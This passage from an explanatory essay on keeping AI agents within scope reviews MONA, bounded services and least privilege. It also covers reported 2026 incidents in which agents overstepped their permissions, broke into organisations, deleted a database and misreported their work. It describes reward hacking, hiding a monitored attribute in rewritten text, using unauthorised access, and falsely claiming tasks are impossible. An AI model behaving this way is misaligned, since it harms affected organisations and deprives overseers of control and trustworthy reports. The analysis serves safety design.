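Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards:

| Setting | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
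|---|---|---|
| A model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | Correct but trivially easy tests, and poor programs that passed them | Lower scores on the model's own tests, but better programs on independent tests |
| A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text | Rewritten text that secretly encoded the nationality | Decisions about as good as possible without the nationality |
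| A simulated agent has to push one block into a hole, watched by a camera that ends the episode | The agent blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks | The agent pushed in one block |

In the loan setting, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model had a strong incentive to pass the nationality on. A monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality, but it described identical finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that it was using the information. The MONA model's performance did not change.

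In a further experiment, the researchers based approval on results. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and they used its score to judge the rewritten text. The hidden code came back, even though training was still short-sighted. So the protection depends on an overseer who judges each step by whether it seems like a good idea, and who will sometimes be wrong.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, or opening a password file. If the overseer approves such a step because it looks like progress, MONA will reinforce it, so developers have to make the steps small enough for an overseer to judge each one accurately. MONA also removes an incentive from training without removing any tendency the model already has. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a character of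 its own might still pursue reward hacks that its training doesn't encourage. MONA also doesn't prevent a model from working out, in the middle of a task, that a password would help.

MONA probably also makes agents less capable, since an agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems, because the risks were still limited and developers could probably detect and correct most reward hacking. The incidents of 2026 have weakened both reasons, since agents broke into real organisations and the agents' developers discovered some of the break-ins only later.

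### Dividing the work among services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different kind of limit, on how much any one system has to do. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues for picturing advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each performing some kind of task, rather than as a single mind pursuing a goal. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises a service as something that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Together the services could be as capable as a general agent, without any of them needing a lasting goal.

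For the billing software, one service might diagnose the failing test, a second propose a change to the code, and a third run the test on the practice database. The diagnostic service would have no use for the password, since its work ends with a diagnosis. No service would benefit from resources that take longer to gather than its task lasts. But the service that runs the test could still use the password immediately, so dividing the work removes only the slow forms of power-seeking.

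An important objection is that competition favours general agents. With narrow services, someone has to divide the job among them, pass results between them and decide what to do when one fails. A company that gives the whole job to a single agent avoids this work and can expect to finish sooner, especially if the agent deals with unforeseen obstacles. Most agents in use today are general models with a narrow assignment, which is consistent with customers preferring them.

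Drexler can reply that his model has room for agents. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing superintelligence*, he called them "useful products of diverse kinds" that are not central to the technology. This answers the objection to his account of how AI develops, but it gives up much of the safety benefit, because agents sold as products are the systems that overreach.

Giving AI systems small assignments also doesn't keep them apart or within those assignments unless something enforces the limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had one small assignment each, but they found a way to communicate and took on aims that nobody had given them.

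### Least privilege

The standard principle for enforcing bounds in computing is least privilege, which comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed to complete the job. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it is useful whether or not a program has motives.

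Two of their other principles matter as much for agents: a system should refuse access unless somebody has granted it, and it should check every attempt at access without relying on an earlier check. The PocketOS deletion involved a failure of least privilege, since a token meant for managing web addresses could also delete a database.

An agent's needs change with each assignment, so its permissions should too. When the company assigns the billing test, it could create a login that works only on the practice database, then cancel it when the test passes. The company would keep the administrator's password off any disk the agent could read. A saved copy of the login would stop working once the test passed, so the agent would have much less to gain from collecting access for later.

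Limiting access is difficult because nobody knows beforehand everything a repair will require. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that must be followed before access is given, so that a person can judge the need. An agent that discovers it needs a second database could ask for access and wait. This works as long as the requests are few enough for someone to read. A person who receives a hundred a day may well start approving them all.

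### When limits make overreach more attractive

Limiting an agent's access removes options but not the agent's reasons for wanting them. Suppose the billing agent values a passing test at 100 points, and its chance of success is 0.90 with the practice login and 0.98 with the administrator's password. Having the password is therefore worth 8 points. If the password is in a file on the disk, the agent can gain those 8 points by opening the file.

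Now suppose the company locks the password away, so that an attempt to get it succeeds only one time in five. If a failed attempt costs nothing and leaves the practice login usable, the expected gain from trying is

s × (p₁ − p₀) × V = 0.2 × (0.98 − 0.90) × 100 = 1.6

where s is the chance that the attempt succeeds. A small risk of discovery, or a little reluctance to break a rule, is now enough to make trying a bad idea.

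But suppose the new restrictions also cut the agent off from the practice database by mistake. Its chance of success by the permitted route falls to zero, and the calculation changes:

| Situation | Permitted chance p₀ | Chance of getting the password s | Value of having it | Expected gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.90 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Limits that leave the task possible | 0.90 | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 |
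| Limits that make the task impossible | 0 | 0.2 | 98 | 19.6 |

The mistaken restrictions give the agent more than twice as much to gain from overreaching as it had with no restrictions. In this example, that happens whenever more than about 8% of attempts succeed. If none can succeed, the agent gains nothing in either case, but real barriers are seldom perfect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. An agent with an impossible task also has a reason to keep looking for such gaps, and thousands of agents searching at once are more likely to find one, as those at Hugging Face did.

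A developer should therefore check that an agent will still be able to do the work before restricting it. If that is uncertain, the agent needs an acceptable way to stop. If an honest report that the task can't be done is worth 90 points to the agent, the password adds only 8 points, and the expected gain from trying for it falls from 19.6 back to 1.6.

Rewarding such reports can encourage an agent to give up on tasks it could finish. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of finishing a difficult task honestly, and success earns 100 points. If a report earns nothing, trying is worth 60 points more on average than giving up. If a report earns 90 points and the agent can still make one after failing, trying first is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96 points, only 6 more than reporting immediately. An agent with a strong inclination to save effort will then claim that the task is impossible. The developer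 can avoid this by rewarding only reports that somebody has confirmed, but checking whether a task is impossible can be harder than doing it.

### Which causes each remedy can address

Whether these remedies would have stopped the billing agent depends on which of the opening section's six explanations is right.

| Remedy | What it can address | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Usefulness to the task, if a permitted plan is good enough | Other goals, access for its own sake, habit, scope errors, chance |
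| Quantilizing | Any goal, even a wrong one, that favours a rare action | Habits and scope errors that are common in ordinary behaviour; chance |
| Impact penalty | Usefulness to the task or another goal, and access for its own sake, if the agent really cares about the penalty; some scope errors | Habit, chance |
| MONA | Habits and goals that training would create by rewarding later success | Usefulness the agent works out during the task, character learned from text, scope errors, chance |
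| Bounded services | Uses of access that outlast the task | Quick uses, habit, scope errors, chance |
| Least privilege | The harm from all six, wherever the barrier holds | The cause itself, in every case |

Satisficing and impact penalties work only if the agent learns the goal its designers wrote down. The CoinRun agent, which ran past its coin, shows that training can produce an agent with a different goal. Developers could instead apply quantilizing from outside the agent, by having ordinary software choose among the actions the model proposes. This would limit even an agent whose goal is unknown.

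An impact penalty can catch a scope error because it depends on what an action does. A billing agent that mistakenly thinks the password belongs to the project would still be penalised for gaining extra power. But the agent has to predict the effect correctly. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the test system, so it would have calculated only a small penalty.

None of the goal designs specifies an agent's permissions. The easiest remedy for scope errors is usually a clear instruction, such as the statement in the shutdown experiments that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else. A model's habits can also depend on the software around it, as the differences between coding products suggest, so changing the product may be easier than retraining the model.

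Least privilege has the broadest effect because it works regardless of what causes the misbehaviour. For the same reason, a developer learns little about an agent from seeing it stay within limits it couldn't cross. The cause is still there if someone later removes a barrier or the agent finds a gap. It would help to record blocked attempts and investigate them as carefully as successful ones.

### Staying within scope as a condition of release

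On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also faulted how the model told users about the work it had done.

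According to Digital Trends, the model could continue a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Moon (2026) mentions only the deception in the headline, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, but Jain named both problems, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI would have held the model back for overstepping its scope alone. The two problems make each other worse, because a user given an inaccurate account of a task can't tell whether the agent stayed within it.

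NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had also improved, becoming less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", such as giving up on hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. This is the same problem as deciding how much to reward an agent for reporting that a task can't be done. An agent will sometimes break into systems if it treats every refusal as an obstacle, but accepting every refusal as final will make it abandon work it could have finished.

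The trade-off can sometimes be avoided. An agent that meets a refusal can look for another permitted route and then ask the user, which is neither lazy nor out of scope. But asking takes the user's time, and Rai notes that OpenAI had designed this model to handle more complex tasks with less human assistance. Companies leave their agents less room to ask when they promise that the agents can do more work alone.

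The published accounts don't settle why the model overstepped. Using outside tools to finish a task looks like narrow instrumental reasoning, but training against laziness could also have given the model a habit of persisting whether or not that helped. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline. It could start by giving the model tasks it can finish by a permitted route and checking whether it still uses outside tools.

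A model that oversteps often enough fails a condition of release, whatever the cause, but the condition protects only the people who would have used the released product. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was still evaluating. Developers have to limit a model's access before they run the first test that could reveal whether it needs those limits.
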